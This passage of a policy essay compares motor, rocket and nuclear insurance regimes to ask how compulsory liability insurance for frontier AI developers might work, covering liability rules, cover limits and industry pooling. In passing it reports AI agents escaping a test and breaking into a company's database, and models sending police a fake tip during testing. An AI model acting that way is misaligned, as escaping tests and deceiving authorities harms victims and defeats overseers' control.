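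The motor rule would also cost more to apply to AI. A motor insurer can spread the cost of dishonest or penniless drivers across all its honest customers. An AI insurer would have only a few frontier developers to insure, so one deception could cost it more than all the premiums it had ever collected. It would charge for that risk or refuse to sell the policy.

### Who pays under other designs

Britain's system is fault-based and generous to those who can prove fault. Most American states also began with a fault-based system, but they require far less cover. Consumer Watchdog's *History of Auto Insurance* notes that most states now require drivers to have insurance, although the details vary widely. Since January 2025, for example, California has required $30,000 of cover for one person's injuries and $60,000 for everyone injured in one accident. A pedestrian with $200,000 of damages could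 collect $30,000 from a driver's minimum policy. She could pursue the driver for the other $170,000, but if he had nothing, she would have to rely on her health insurance, any cover she had bought against underinsured drivers, or her own savings.

Under Sweden's Traffic Damage Act of 1975, by contrast, the insurance on a vehicle pays for injuries that arise from its use in traffic, whether or not anyone drove carelessly. Injured people receive roughly what a court would award in damages, and the driver has the same protection as passengers and pedestrians. The pedestrian who ran out from behind a van would be paid in Sweden, because ordinary carelessness would not reduce her compensation. Vehicle owners as a group bear the cost through their premiums.

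New South Wales combines no-fault and fault-based compensation. Under a law that took effect in December 2017, the compulsory policy pays for treatment and part of an injured person's lost income, whoever was at fault. These benefits now last up to 52 weeks for people who were mostly at fault or had only minor injuries. People with more serious injuries that were mainly someone else's fault can receive benefits for longer and may also claim damages. The policy does not cover property damage, so owners insure their cars separately or pay for repairs themselves.

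The table shows what the compulsory policy would pay for injuries in the four places.

| Place | Pedestrian hit by a careless driver | Driver who caused the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Full damages | Nothing |
| California | Damages up to the policy limit | Nothing |
| Sweden | Full damages, without having to prove carelessness | Full damages, reduced in cases such as gross negligence |
| New South Wales | Benefits, and damages if the injury is serious enough | Benefits for up to 52 weeks |

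In 1971 Massachusetts adopted an idea its officials had set aside in 1920 and became the first American state with a partly no-fault system, in which a vehicle's insurer pays medical bills and lost wages up to a limit, regardless of who was at fault. About a dozen states now have similar systems.

A no-fault design looks attractive for AI because victims would not have to prove that a developer was careless, which may take expert knowledge and access to the company's records. They would still have to prove that a particular system caused the harm. This is usually simple in Swedish motor accidents, where the car was at the scene and can be identified by its number plate. Compensating the party who caused the accident also makes less sense for a developer, whose losses are commercial, than for an injured driver.

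California's design is closest to what the private insurance market could currently offer frontier developers. The policy would pay the first part of a large loss, and the developer would pay the rest from its own assets. If those ran out, bystanders would bear the remaining loss.

### What makes drivers easy to insure

All these designs work only if insurers will sell policies at prices most drivers can afford. Five features of driving make that possible, and they can serve as a checklist for AI.

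1. There are many similar policyholders. If a million drivers each have a one-in-twenty chance of a claim in a year, and crashes are independent, an insurer should expect 50,000 claims. In nineteen years out of twenty the actual number will be within about 430 of that. Now suppose there are ten AI developers, each with a 1 percent chance of a very large claim in a year. The insurer should expect one such claim per decade, but there is a 37 percent chance of none and a 26 percent chance of two or more. How many developers would an AI insurer have, and how much would one developer's record reveal about another's risk?

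2. Claims are frequent and mostly small. This lets insurers correct their mistakes. Constable, in *Massachusetts Compulsory Automobile Liability Insurance*, notes that the state's insurance commissioner set the first compulsory rates in September 1926, before there were any claims under the new law to learn from. Boston drivers with one class of car paid $31 in 1927 and 1928. By 1929 there was enough evidence to charge them $49, while drivers in Pittsfield, at the other end of the state, went from $18 to $16. With ten AI developers, a decade without a large claim would say surprisingly little. It would be only about two and a half times as likely if the yearly risk for each were one in a thousand as if it were one in a hundred. Smaller AI claims would arrive sooner, but would they reveal anything about the large ones?

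3. Crashes are mostly independent of each other. An icy morning can cause hundreds of them, but one driver's mistake does not make a million others brake late. Blanchard's figures for Massachusetts show how steady the total can be. Between 1927 and 1935 the yearly cost of compulsory claims ranged from about $12 million to $18 million, and it never changed by more than 16 percent from one year to the next. That period included the worst of the Depression. Copies of an AI model share the same flaws, so a fault that harms one user's victims might harm many people at once. Could an insurer limit how much it would lose from a single flaw?

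4. The causes are usually visible. A crash happens at a known place and time, often in front of witnesses, and it leaves skid marks and damaged metal. Courts have heard so many driving cases that insurers can usually predict who will be liable and roughly what the injury is worth. Would a court be able to tell whether an AI system caused a loss, and whether the developer, the customer or someone else should pay for it?

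5. Vehicles are easy to identify. A number plate connects a car to its keeper and usually to a policy, and the driver has a legal duty to give the insurer's name to anyone who makes a claim. Drivers who flee are enough of a problem that Britain needs a separate scheme for their victims, but most crashes lead to an insurer fairly quickly. Could someone harmed by an AI agent find out which model was involved and who insured its developer?

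## Deciding which harms the policy must cover

Liability insurance pays only when the policyholder is liable, even if the policy has no limit. Deciding which harms the policy must cover therefore mostly means deciding who is liable for them.

Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, explain why requiring insurance can't solve this problem. If courts don't hold developers liable for some kind of harm, insurers never pay for it and have no reason to charge for it, so premiums no longer reflect the real risk. Developers could avoid liability through a gap in the law, a safe harbour (a rule that protects companies from lawsuits if they take certain steps), a federal law that overrides state law, or weak enforcement. In the earlier example, the developer's system caused $2 billion of expected harm a year. If courts made the developer pay for only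 a tenth of that, the premium for full cover would be $0.2 billion, no more than the developer stood to lose without insurance.

In the same comments, Weil and Arnold reject a tax on AI risk because nobody can measure the risk in advance. They prefer liability, which applies only after harm has happened. But an insurer also has to set its premium in advance, so compulsory insurance loses part of the advantage they claim for liability.

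### What American courts might award

Nobody can yet say how much AI harm an American developer would have to pay for. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the main federal law against hacking requires proof of intent, which is hard to show when an AI agent acted on its own. Weil pointed out that current law might hold nobody responsible when an agent does something a person could be prosecuted for.

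The Trump administration has still relied on liability. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent said that the government would not become a "liability shield" for AI companies. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reports that Bessent held OpenAI's management responsible when the company's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face's database. On 9 October, the president's AI task force told companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy "any and all harm", according to Eastland. Anthropic had just revealed that its models had sent the police a fake tip during testing.

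On 12 November the task force changed direction. Eastland found that task force officials urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for the next 12 months, and possibly longer, so that companies would report more incidents. An insurer would learn little from any of these statements. The October warning threatened unspecified consequences and gave victims no new claim. The November advice concerned action by regulators, so it would not by itself reduce the damages a developer owes to someone it has harmed.

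Bills in Congress would give insurers a clearer idea of who is liable for harm caused by AI. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want to make operators and developers of AI agents liable for hacking by those agents, under civil and criminal law (Graham 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. Representative Lori Trahan has released a draft that would go further and hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care.

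### Negligence or strict liability

The Hawley–Murphy standard for developers resembles negligence, while Trahan's is strict liability. Suppose a developer's models cause ten accidents in a year, each costing outsiders $30 million, and courts find the developer careless in three of them. The insurer would pay all $300 million under strict liability but only $90 million under negligence, leaving the victims of the other seven accidents to bear $210 million themselves.

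Strict liability would make the policy more expensive but possibly easier to price. Under both strict liability and negligence, an AI insurer would have to forecast how often models cause harm, but under negligence it would also have to predict what judges will eventually decide a careful developer should have done.

It also spares victims from having to prove what went on inside the company. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, relies heavily on this argument. Its *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) calls proof of negligence "an impossible burden" when the evidence about design, training and safety choices stays inside a few laboratories. "Impossible" seems too strong, since courts can order companies to hand over documents, but a single injured person would struggle to pay for the experts needed to read them.

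The usual worry about strict liability is that it will lead to too many lawsuits. Weil and Arnold think this worry is weakest where the trigger for liability is clear and rare, as with extreme risks, and strongest where people often get hurt even though everyone was careful, as in healthcare. On that view, a lawmaker might choose strict liability for disasters and negligence for everyday harm. The insurer would then have to cover both under one policy, and a great deal of money would depend on how the law distinguished disasters from everyday harm.

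### Developer, deployer or user

Under compulsory motor insurance, the people who use and keep cars must insure them, but carmakers need not. The closest equivalent to a driver is the person who types instructions into a model. But a model may have hundreds of millions of users, no authority could check that all of them were insured, and a single user could do far more damage than any ordinary policy would cover.

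A deployer, a business that builds the model into its own product, knows more than the developer about the setting where the model is used. A hospital, for example, knows whether its staff check the model's advice. But many deployers are small and can't test or repair the underlying model. The Future of Life Institute says that developers use contracts to push liability onto these businesses. Weil and Arnold would give companies wide freedom to divide liability by contract, except for harm to third parties, who never had a chance to negotiate.

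It makes sense to require frontier developers to insure against flaws in their models, because there are few enough of them to police and each can fix a fault for every user at once. But that requirement leaves open who should pay when a flaw and a careless deployment both contribute to a harm, and victims might wait years while the developer and the deployer blame each other.

Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must pay the people who are hurt. The Act covers only vehicles that the government has recognised as able to drive themselves. If such a car fails to brake and hits a cyclist, she has to show that the car caused the accident, but not that anyone was careless or that the software was defective. The insurer pays her and may then claim the money from anyone else liable to her, such as the manufacturer.

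The Act also lets a policy exclude the car owner's own injuries if he altered the software in a way the policy forbids, or failed to install an update that he knew was critical to safety. The insurer must still pay the cyclist, though it may recover the money from the owner.

An AI law could work in the same way. If a bank's AI agent wrecked a stranger's accounts, the bank's insurer would pay and then pursue the developer. The victim would only need to know that the bank's agent did the damage, not which company was at fault. The insurer's claim would still depend on the developer being liable to somebody, and the developer may not be. Manufacturers are usually liable for defective products, but the Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) notes that American courts are unsure whether an AI model is a product at all. The institute has drafted a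 bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), that would classify frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. Without a law like this, deployers' insurers might have to pay for developers' mistakes and would charge deployers more to cover the cost.

### Which losses count

British motor policies must cover death, injury and damage to property. If a driver crashes into a bakery, he owes the baker for the broken window and usually for the trade lost while the shop is repaired. The café next door normally gets nothing for the customers it lost because the police closed the street. Courts restrict claims for purely financial loss because one accident can cause so many of them.

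Much of the harm from AI would be like the café's. If an agent disabled a payments company for a day, few people would be injured and perhaps nothing would be physically damaged, but every shop that used the company would lose sales. Copying the motor list would leave these shops without cover, while adding all financial loss would make the insurer liable for thousands of claims from a single event. A compromise would be to cover financial loss only from certain causes, such as a break-in to the victim's own computers, which would allow the payments company to claim but not the shops.

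Liability insurance works less well for harm that is spread over many people in small amounts. Suppose a model helps fraudsters take $20 each from ten million people, for a total of $200 million. Hardly anyone sues over $20. If one victim in fifty claimed, the insurer would pay $4 million. Class actions, in which one case covers many victims, could raise that figure. Regulators could also fine the developer, but liability policies generally don't cover fines.

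### When someone does it on purpose

Insurers do not normally pay for harm that their customers cause deliberately. Motor law needed a way around this, because injured pedestrians need the money just as much when the driver hit them on purpose.

The Court of Appeal considered whether compulsory insurance must cover deliberate harm in *Hardy v Motor Insurers' Bureau* (1964), in which an uninsured driver had dragged a security officer who was trying to stop him. The bureau argued that the law could not require drivers to insure this liability, because nobody can lawfully insure against his own crime. The court disagreed and made the bureau pay. The House of Lords confirmed the rule in *Gardner v Moore* (1984), after another uninsured driver deliberately ran a man down.

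A later appeal judge, Sir John Laws, reconciled two principles in a passage that Tugendhat quotes in *Bristol Alliance Ltd v Williams & Anor* (2011). A wrongdoer must not profit from his own crime, so the driver can't use the policy for his own benefit. But road traffic law also aims to ensure that "innocent third parties should be protected so far as money can do it", so the victim can still collect.

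The Bristol case tested how far this protection goes. In December 2008, a man drove into a department store in Bristol and did more than £200,000 of damage. His motor insurer said that he had been trying to kill himself, and his policy excluded deliberate acts. The store's insurers paid for the repairs and then tried to recover the money from the motor insurer. The High Court ruled for them, but the Court of Appeal reversed the decision in October 2012, holding that the motor insurer did not have to pay the judgment if the policy excluded the damage (LCCSA's *EUI LTD v BRISTOL ALLIANCE LTD PARTNERSHIP (2012)* (2012)).

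Most victims would still have had another way to collect. A driver whose policy does not cover the crash counts as uninsured, so the victim can turn to the Motor Insurers' Bureau. Under the bureau's rules, the company that had insured the car generally had to pay anyway. As Tugendhat noted, motor insurers therefore often had nothing to gain by proving that a crash was deliberate. The Bristol insurer did have something to gain, because the bureau did not pay claims that another insurer had taken over from the victim. The store's insurers therefore had to bear the loss, although an injured pedestrian would have received damages.

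Until 2019, the company that insured a terrorist's car had to compensate victims out of its own funds (CMS, *UK motor insurers vote to mutualise vehicle-related terrorism claims*). After several vehicle attacks, some insurers and reinsurers considered excluding such attacks from their policies (Mondaq). The British Insurance Brokers' Association said that using a vehicle as a weapon "is not what motor insurance is designed for", and that leaving one insurer to pay the claims alone was unfair and unsustainable (Pinsent Masons).

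So the insurers agreed to share the cost. In a consultation, bureau members with 83 percent of the votes supported a change and members with 7 percent opposed it (MIB, 2018). A formal ballot then passed the required threshold of 75 percent. According to the bureau's *UK motor insurers vote to mutualise risks for terrorism claims* (MIB, 2018), the bureau itself pays the victims of attacks that happen on or after 1 January 2019, from a levy on all motor insurers.

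### A user who turns a model on a stranger

Suppose a man uses a frontier model to break into a small firm's computers and wipe its records. He is liable but has no insurance and could never pay. The developer has a large policy, but it covers the developer's own liability, and the developer may not be liable for his crime. Compulsory motor insurance covers the wrongdoer's own use of the car, but simply requiring developers to buy insurance would not cover a user's liability for misusing a model.

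A lawmaker could fix this by making developers liable for some deliberate misuse, either strictly or when they failed to take reasonable precautions. Lawmakers could also borrow from section 151 of the Road Traffic Act, which can treat a motor policy as though it insured everyone who drives the car, even a thief. The developer's policy would then pay judgments against people who misused its model, without proof that the developer did wrong. The victim would still need to find and sue the person who misused the model, which might be the hardest part.

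Both ideas face a fair objection. Designing a product to withstand users' mistakes is usually worthwhile because the maker does the work once and everyone benefits, but malicious users adapt to whatever the maker does. The damage they could do is also enormous compared with the price of a subscription. And people don't expect a carmaker to pay when a driver hits someone on purpose.

A developer that runs its model on its own servers has much more control over how the model is used than a carmaker has over a car it has sold. It can check who its customers are, refuse requests, look for patterns of abuse and close accounts. If it pays nothing when these measures fail, it has less reason to spend money on them. That seems a good argument for making it liable, at least when its precautions were poor, although liability would also encourage developers to watch their users more closely than many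 people would like. The argument is much weaker once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because anyone can then run a copy where the developer can't see it.

Pooling misuse claims would be riskier for AI than it was for vehicle terrorism. Motor insurers lost little by sharing those claims because they could hardly tell which customer would attack a crowd. AI developers differ in how well they prevent misuse, and a levy based on market share would charge careful and careless ones at the same rate. The bureau's consultation raised the option of pooling only the part of each claim above some threshold. Motor insurers chose to pool the whole amount, but a threshold would suit AI better because each developer's own insurer would still pay for ordinary cases.

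### Opposite rules for a hundred deaths

Two bills from 2026 show how much the value of an insurance requirement would depend on the liability rules that accompany it. The first, Illinois SB 3444, would have protected developers from liability for "critical harms". The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026) defines these as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage, involving either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or an AI that did something criminal without meaningful human intervention. A developer would have owed nothing if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and a transparency report, and had followed the protocol before release.

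Under the Illinois bill, a developer whose ordinary carelessness helped someone kill 60 people with a pathogen could have been liable for all the deaths, but if 5,000 people had died, neither the developer nor its insurer would have owed anything. An uncapped policy would have been cheap because the bill removed the largest claims.

OpenAI testified in favour of the bill, and Anthropic opposed it. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company supported "approaches like this", according to PPC Land (2026). Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI suggested requiring companies to carry insurance instead, which would push insurers to work out the risks. In May, OpenAI told the state senate that "we do not support the liability safe harbor", and that it had not previously commented on that part of the bill (Miller (2026), in *It's just a bill*).

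SB 3444 has not reached a floor vote. The Illinois senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May (Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026)), and BillTrack50 still listed that as the last action in July. The bill will lapse unless it passes before the current legislature ends in January 2027. Illinois instead enacted an audit law, SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July (Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026)).

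Later that month, the Future of Life Institute published the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for any state to adopt. It also uses thresholds of 100 deaths and $1 billion of property damage, but would make developers strictly liable for harms above them. Strict liability would also apply to substantial injury to 500 people or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. A developer could not defend itself by saying that the AI model had acted autonomously.

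The bill adds up all the deaths that a developer's models cause over any 12 months, even in separate events, so a hundred unrelated deaths after bad medical advice might qualify. Neither the first victim's family nor the developer's insurer would know whether the family had to prove negligence until the hundredth death. The insurer might then have to reopen dozens of claims it had already rejected.

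The bill makes the frontier developers that contributed to a model jointly and severally liable. A victim could collect everything from any one of them, and that developer could then seek the others' shares. Suppose one company trains a model, another makes it more dangerous through further training, and a court puts 80 percent of the blame on the second. If the second company is bankrupt, the first company's insurer pays the full amount. Anyone insuring the first company would therefore want to know who was going to build on its model.

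The bill does not require insurance. Its drafters say that no individual victim, deployer or downstream provider could absorb or insure against such harm, but they do not say how a developer would pay for it. A company with $20 billion could not pay a $200 billion claim in full, so a state that wanted victims to be compensated would need to add an insurance requirement.

### A hospital and an unknown attacker

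Suppose that a developer releases a model's weights, and a stranger downloads them, strips out the safeguards and uses the altered model to attack a hospital. The attack ruins $3 million of equipment and costs another $37 million in lost income and recovery work. Nobody dies, and nobody finds the attacker. (The case and the amounts are invented.)

A rule that made users insure would be useless here, because the attacker would not have bought a policy and the hospital has nobody to sue. The table shows when the developer might owe the hospital money. It assumes that investigators can identify the model, which they may not manage if the attacker ran it on private machines. (Victims of systems that nobody can trace need a separate arrangement.)

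| Rule | Would the developer be liable? |
|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | Only if releasing the weights was careless and the court still blames the developer after a stranger's crime |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | If its limits on the model's hacking skills were not reasonable |
| Trahan's draft | Probably, if the final text reaches models that strangers have altered |
| Future of Life Institute bill | If one hospital's failure counts as a significant disruption of critical infrastructure |
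| Illinois SB 3444 | As under ordinary negligence, because the harm is too small for the shield |

Under the Hawley–Murphy bill, the parties would probably dispute whether a limit is reasonable if a stranger can remove it. If the court decided it was not, nearly every release of a capable model's weights would create liability, but otherwise the hospital would have to pay for an attack that the developer could have foreseen.

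Under the Future of Life Institute's bill, the developer of an open-weight model would be strictly liable for five years after release for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any version of the model. But $40 million is far below the bill's $1 billion threshold for property damage, so the hospital would have to rely on the bill's wording on critical infrastructure. An attack that closed every hospital in a city would almost certainly qualify. An attack on one hospital might not, especially if the hospital is small, and it would then have to prove negligence.

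A pay-first rule like the one for self-driving cars would suit the hospital best. The developer's insurer would pay without proof of fault, even though someone had tampered with the software, and would then try to recover the money from the attacker. With nobody to recover it from, the insurer would keep the loss. It would have to set its premium without knowing how many altered copies existed or what their owners wanted to do with them, so it might well refuse to insure open releases at all. (Some insurers already exclude AI from their policies.)

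If the hospital had its own cyber insurance, that insurer would probably pay first and take over the claim, as the store's insurers did in Bristol. Lawmakers would have to decide whether the developer's policy should reimburse the hospital's insurer. Refusing would make the compulsory cover cheaper, and the hospital would still be paid. But a developer would then pay less for harming well-insured victims, so it would have less reason to take care.

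The developer would also need cover for claims made years after release. Under the institute's bill, someone harmed at the end of the five years could sue up to six years after discovering the injury. A developer that released weights in January 2027 could therefore face a new claim in January 2038. Many liability policies run for a year and cover only claims made during that year, so the developer would have to keep renewing its cover long after it had stopped selling the model. A licensing authority could threaten to withdraw the licence if the developer let its cover lapse, but that would not recall the copies people had already downloaded.

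## Deciding how much cover to require

Motor laws differ widely in how much cover they require. Britain requires unlimited cover for injuries. The European Union sets minimum sums that its members can raise, and France, Belgium and Ireland require unlimited injury cover. American states require far less. The table shows the legal minimum cover for drivers.

| Place | Injuries | Property damage, per accident |
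|---|---|---|
| Britain | Unlimited | £1.2 million |
| EU minimum | €6.45 million per accident or €1.3 million per person | €1.3 million |
| North Carolina | $50,000 per person, $100,000 per accident | $50,000 |
| Massachusetts | $25,000 per person, $50,000 per accident | $30,000 |
| Pennsylvania | $15,000 per person, $30,000 per accident | $5,000 |

Low minimums help poorer drivers afford a policy but leave less money for the people they injure. If a driver with Pennsylvania's minimum badly injures three people, the victims have $30,000 of cover to share. When a law states a fixed sum, inflation reduces its value over time. The $5,000 per person that Massachusetts required in 1927 would be more than $90,000 in today's money, but the state's minimum is only $25,000, even after an increase in July 2025. The European Commission reviews the EU's minimums every five years in line with prices.

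Affordability is a weak reason to set a low minimum for AI cover, because frontier developers are rich. A fixed minimum would probably go out of date even faster than it does for cars, since each new model may be able to do more damage than the last.

### How an insurer can promise unlimited cover

An insurer can reasonably promise unlimited cover for a car because the damage a single car can do is limited. One of the worst British cases happened in February 2001 at Great Heck, near Selby in Yorkshire. A driver who had hardly slept ran his Land Rover off a motorway and onto a main railway line. A passenger train hit it at more than 100 miles an hour, left the rails and collided with a coal train coming the other way. Ten people died and more than 80 were seriously hurt.

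The driver's insurer faced claims of more than £20 million. Some were for damage to the trains, although the law at the time required only £250,000 of cover for property damage. The insurer tried to make the government pay part of the claims, arguing that the roadside barrier was too short, but lost in the High Court in 2003.

A £50 million bill is huge for one careless driver but small for the industry. British motor insurers now collect roughly £20 billion a year in premiums. A £50 million crash every year would use up a quarter of one percent of that, or less than £2 for each insured vehicle. A small insurer might pay the first £2 million of any crash and buy reinsurance for everything above that. Reinsurers sell the same protection to many insurers, and few crashes are expensive enough for them to have to pay.

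Even so, reinsurers have been uneasy about unlimited motor cover. A vehicle can cause even more harm than a car that derails a train. In 1999 a lorry fire in the Mont Blanc tunnel led to 39 deaths and closed the tunnel for three years. In the early 2000s, big reinsurers became unwilling to back unlimited policies in some countries. German law requires only a fixed minimum, so German insurers replaced their unlimited policies with ones typically capped at €50 million or €100 million. British law requires unlimited cover for injuries, so British insurers could not cap it, and reinsurers kept backing it at a price. For property damage, British policies are now commonly capped at £20 million for a private car and £5 million for a commercial vehicle.

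Unlimited cover works best in motor insurance, but even there insurers limit it wherever the law allows. They do so despite knowing roughly how bad a crash can be, whereas no one knows even roughly how much harm a frontier model could cause.

### What an uncapped AI policy would be worth

An insurer can pay no more than it and its reinsurers can raise, so an uncapped AI policy would still have a hidden limit. In the earlier example, an insurer with $50 billion expected to lose $0.5 billion a year on the $200 billion risk. An insurer with $5 billion would expect to lose only $0.05 billion a year, because it would go bankrupt after paying $5 billion. It could therefore sell the same unlimited policy for a tenth of the price.

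A developer that only wanted its licence would choose the cheaper policy. If the disaster happened, an insurer that sold car and home policies might also be unable to pay motorists and homeowners who had nothing to do with AI. Regulators normally stop insurers from taking on so much risk in one place, so a well-run insurer would probably refuse to write an uncapped AI policy.

At least one developer doubts that enough cover exists. In its *Form S-1* (2026), which American companies must publish before they sell shares to the public, Anthropic warned that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026). The filing, made on 26 October 2026, added that one insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic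 IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). The company can afford the premiums, since it had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of the year.

Companies list risks in these documents partly to protect themselves if investors later sue, so the warning doesn't show how likely a catastrophe is. Anthropic did go further than most, with about 90 pages on risk (ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026)). The company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement is better evidence of how thin the cover is. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that insurance did not fully pay for it. Whether limits or exclusions caused the shortfall, it arose from a commercial dispute in which nobody was hurt. According to Sellers, the filing also discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises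 to reimburse someone else's losses without limit.

Insurers' capacity to cover AI risks may grow. Semafor compared the gap with the early years of cyber insurance, when insurers had little history to go on and lost heavily. They adapted by raising premiums, using more data and narrowing what they covered. This gives lawmakers reason to hope that some AI insurance will be available, but much less reason to hope for unlimited cover.

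Insurance capacity would have to grow a great deal to match the largest losses. The world's reinsurers together have over $700 billion of capital, and they need it for hurricanes and earthquakes as well. Weil's figure of $16 trillion for Covid-19 is more than 20 times as much. The comparison is a little unfair, because that estimate puts a price on deaths and illness and also counts lost business of a kind that courts rarely compensate. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) gives a smaller example, Hurricane Katrina, which did an estimated $125 billion of damage. Reinsurers would have to risk more than a sixth of their capital on one developer to cover even that.

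### Setting the sum by the worst likely accident

American law on rocket launches offers a way to choose a limit. A company needs a licence from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to launch, and it must show that it can pay for harm to the public. The FAA sets the amount separately for each licence. It looks at where the rocket could fail, where the debris would fall, and how many people and buildings are underneath. From this it works out the maximum probable loss. The chance that claims by the public will exceed this sum is no more than about one in ten million.

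Suppose the FAA finds a one-in-ten-thousand chance of more than $20 million of harm and a one-in-ten-million chance of more than $150 million. The launch company must then insure for $150 million. The law never requires more than $500 million, or more than insurers will sell at a reasonable price. Above the insured amount, the government will pay claims up to a ceiling of $1.5 billion in 1989 money, roughly $4 billion today, but only if Congress votes the funds after the harm occurs. The company is liable for anything beyond that.

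This method is appealing for AI because a developer with a small, closely monitored model would need less cover than one releasing the weights of a powerful model. But it works for rockets because the damage they can do is limited. A falling rocket can hit only what is beneath it, so a stricter standard raises the required cover by a manageable amount.

AI losses may keep growing as rarer events are considered. Suppose the yearly chance of a developer's models doing more than $1 billion of harm is one in a hundred, the chance of more than $10 billion is one in a thousand, and each further tenfold increase in harm is a tenth as likely. A one-in-a-hundred standard would then require $1 billion of cover, and a one-in-ten-thousand standard would require $100 billion. The one-in-ten-million standard for rockets would require $100 trillion, close to the world's annual output. If AI risk looks anything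 like this, the maximum probable loss depends mostly on which probability the lawmaker chooses.

It may be easier to base the requirement on particular disasters. The US government's terrorism insurance programme asks insurers to work out their total losses in set scenarios, such as a cyberattack that disables several cloud-computing platforms or a bomb that destroys much of a port. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* proposes a similar exercise for catastrophic AI risks. A licensing authority could then require enough cover for, say, a week-long failure of a region's hospital systems without first estimating how likely it was, though the insurer would still have to. But officials might choose scenarios they found easy to imagine, which for a new technology may leave out the worst ones.

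### Making the whole industry pay

Nuclear power posed a similar problem in the 1950s because the worst accident could cost far more than any insurer would cover. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which now provides cover in layers.

The owner of each large US nuclear power station buys $500 million of liability insurance from a pool of insurers. If an accident costs more, the owners of all large US reactors must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, whoever caused it. With about 95 reactors, this adds nearly $16 billion, for a total of just over $16 billion, where the law caps the industry's liability. Congress has promised to consider what else to do for the victims, but has not committed to any particular sum.

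The second layer costs the owners almost nothing until there is an accident, and it has never paid out. The insurers covered the claims and legal costs from the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, which came to about $71 million. Collecting the full amount from the owners would take more than six years, because they need not contribute more than about $25 million per reactor in any year. The full amount might also be far too small. The operator of the Fukushima plant in Japan has paid more than ¥10 trillion (around $70 billion) in compensation since the 2011 accident.

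Trout adapted this law to AI in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*. Besides the strict, capped liability described earlier, he wants it to be exclusive, so that victims could claim only from the developer. An insurer would then know that it wouldn't also have to pay for the same disaster under policies it had sold to a cloud provider or a bank that used the model.

The cap is the most contentious part because it seems to excuse developers from liability for the worst harm. Trout replies that bankruptcy already caps what they pay, and that a legal cap well above their assets, combined with compulsory insurance, would make them bear more of the cost than they do now. He also thinks a cap much higher than about $200 billion would make developers do less without making them take more care.

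This argument depends on frontier AI being worth the risk, because doing less might be the right outcome if a system's expected harm exceeds its value. Trout says that AI may bring large benefits to outsiders, and he sees this as a reason to keep premiums affordable. The supply of insurance is a bigger problem. After almost seventy years, the American nuclear insurance pool sells $500 million of cover per site. A $200 billion policy would be 400 times as large, and insurers understand frontier AI less well than nuclear power.

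Trout also expects insurers to make developers safer, which is part of the reason to require a large amount of cover. Ordinarily, an insurer that pays for safety research also helps its competitors, so insurers fund little of it. American nuclear insurers avoid this problem by selling liability cover through a single pool. The pool's engineers inspect the plants and share their recommendations with the owners. Trout thinks AI insurers would have to pool their capital too, though he doesn't expect them to replace regulators.

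Friedman, then a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, proposed shared residual liability, under which all the other frontier developers would have to cover the rest if one caused a catastrophe and could not pay for it in full. Insurance would pay first, so the more cover a developer had bought, the larger the loss would have to be before its rivals contributed. Friedman's model was the state associations that pay claims when insurers fail, but Weil notes that this kind of sharing would also mirror the nuclear industry's contributions. Unlike the Price-Anderson Act, which caps those contributions, the proposal sets no maximum, so in principle one disaster could bankrupt every frontier developer.

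Friedman hopes this would weaken the race between developers. A company that slows down to do safety work now falls behind its rivals. If it had to pay for its rivals' disasters, it would want them to be careful too, and might share its safety tools with them or press them to accept outside audits. He suggests exempting such agreements from antitrust law.

Some evidence for this comes from nuclear power. Trout describes a mutual insurer whose members must all join an industry body that inspects their plants. When one company ignored warnings, the body took them to the company's board and the nuclear regulator, and the company's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. But nuclear operators mostly sell electricity in different places, so they lose little by letting another operator's engineers inspect their plants. AI developers compete directly and guard their methods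 closely, so inspections by rivals would be much harder to arrange.

Friedman would divide the bill according to how risky each developer is, using a formula based on factors such as computing power, model size and AI revenue. He compares this with the way American banks pay for deposit insurance. But the factors he gives as examples measure size better than danger. A large, careful developer would owe more than a small, reckless one, and could reduce its share only by shrinking. The formula would need some measure of safety practices to have the effect he wants.

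The other design question is when rivals start paying. Under the simplest rule, which Friedman thinks best limits moral hazard, they pay only after the developer at fault has run out of money. But he worries that bankruptcy might destroy a company on the verge of a safety breakthrough, or leave its models in worse hands. So he also considers having rivals pay once the developer has paid a fixed sum or a percentage of what it can pay, or letting an official decide. Any help that kept the company alive could be a loan. A lawmaker might reasonably be suspicious of these exceptions, since the company asking for rescue would have just caused a catastrophe.

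### Collecting the money first

Every layer so far relies on someone keeping a promise to pay after a disaster. A catastrophe bond avoids this because investors put up the money in advance. Reti and Weil proposed such bonds for AI in a January 2026 essay for AI Frontiers.

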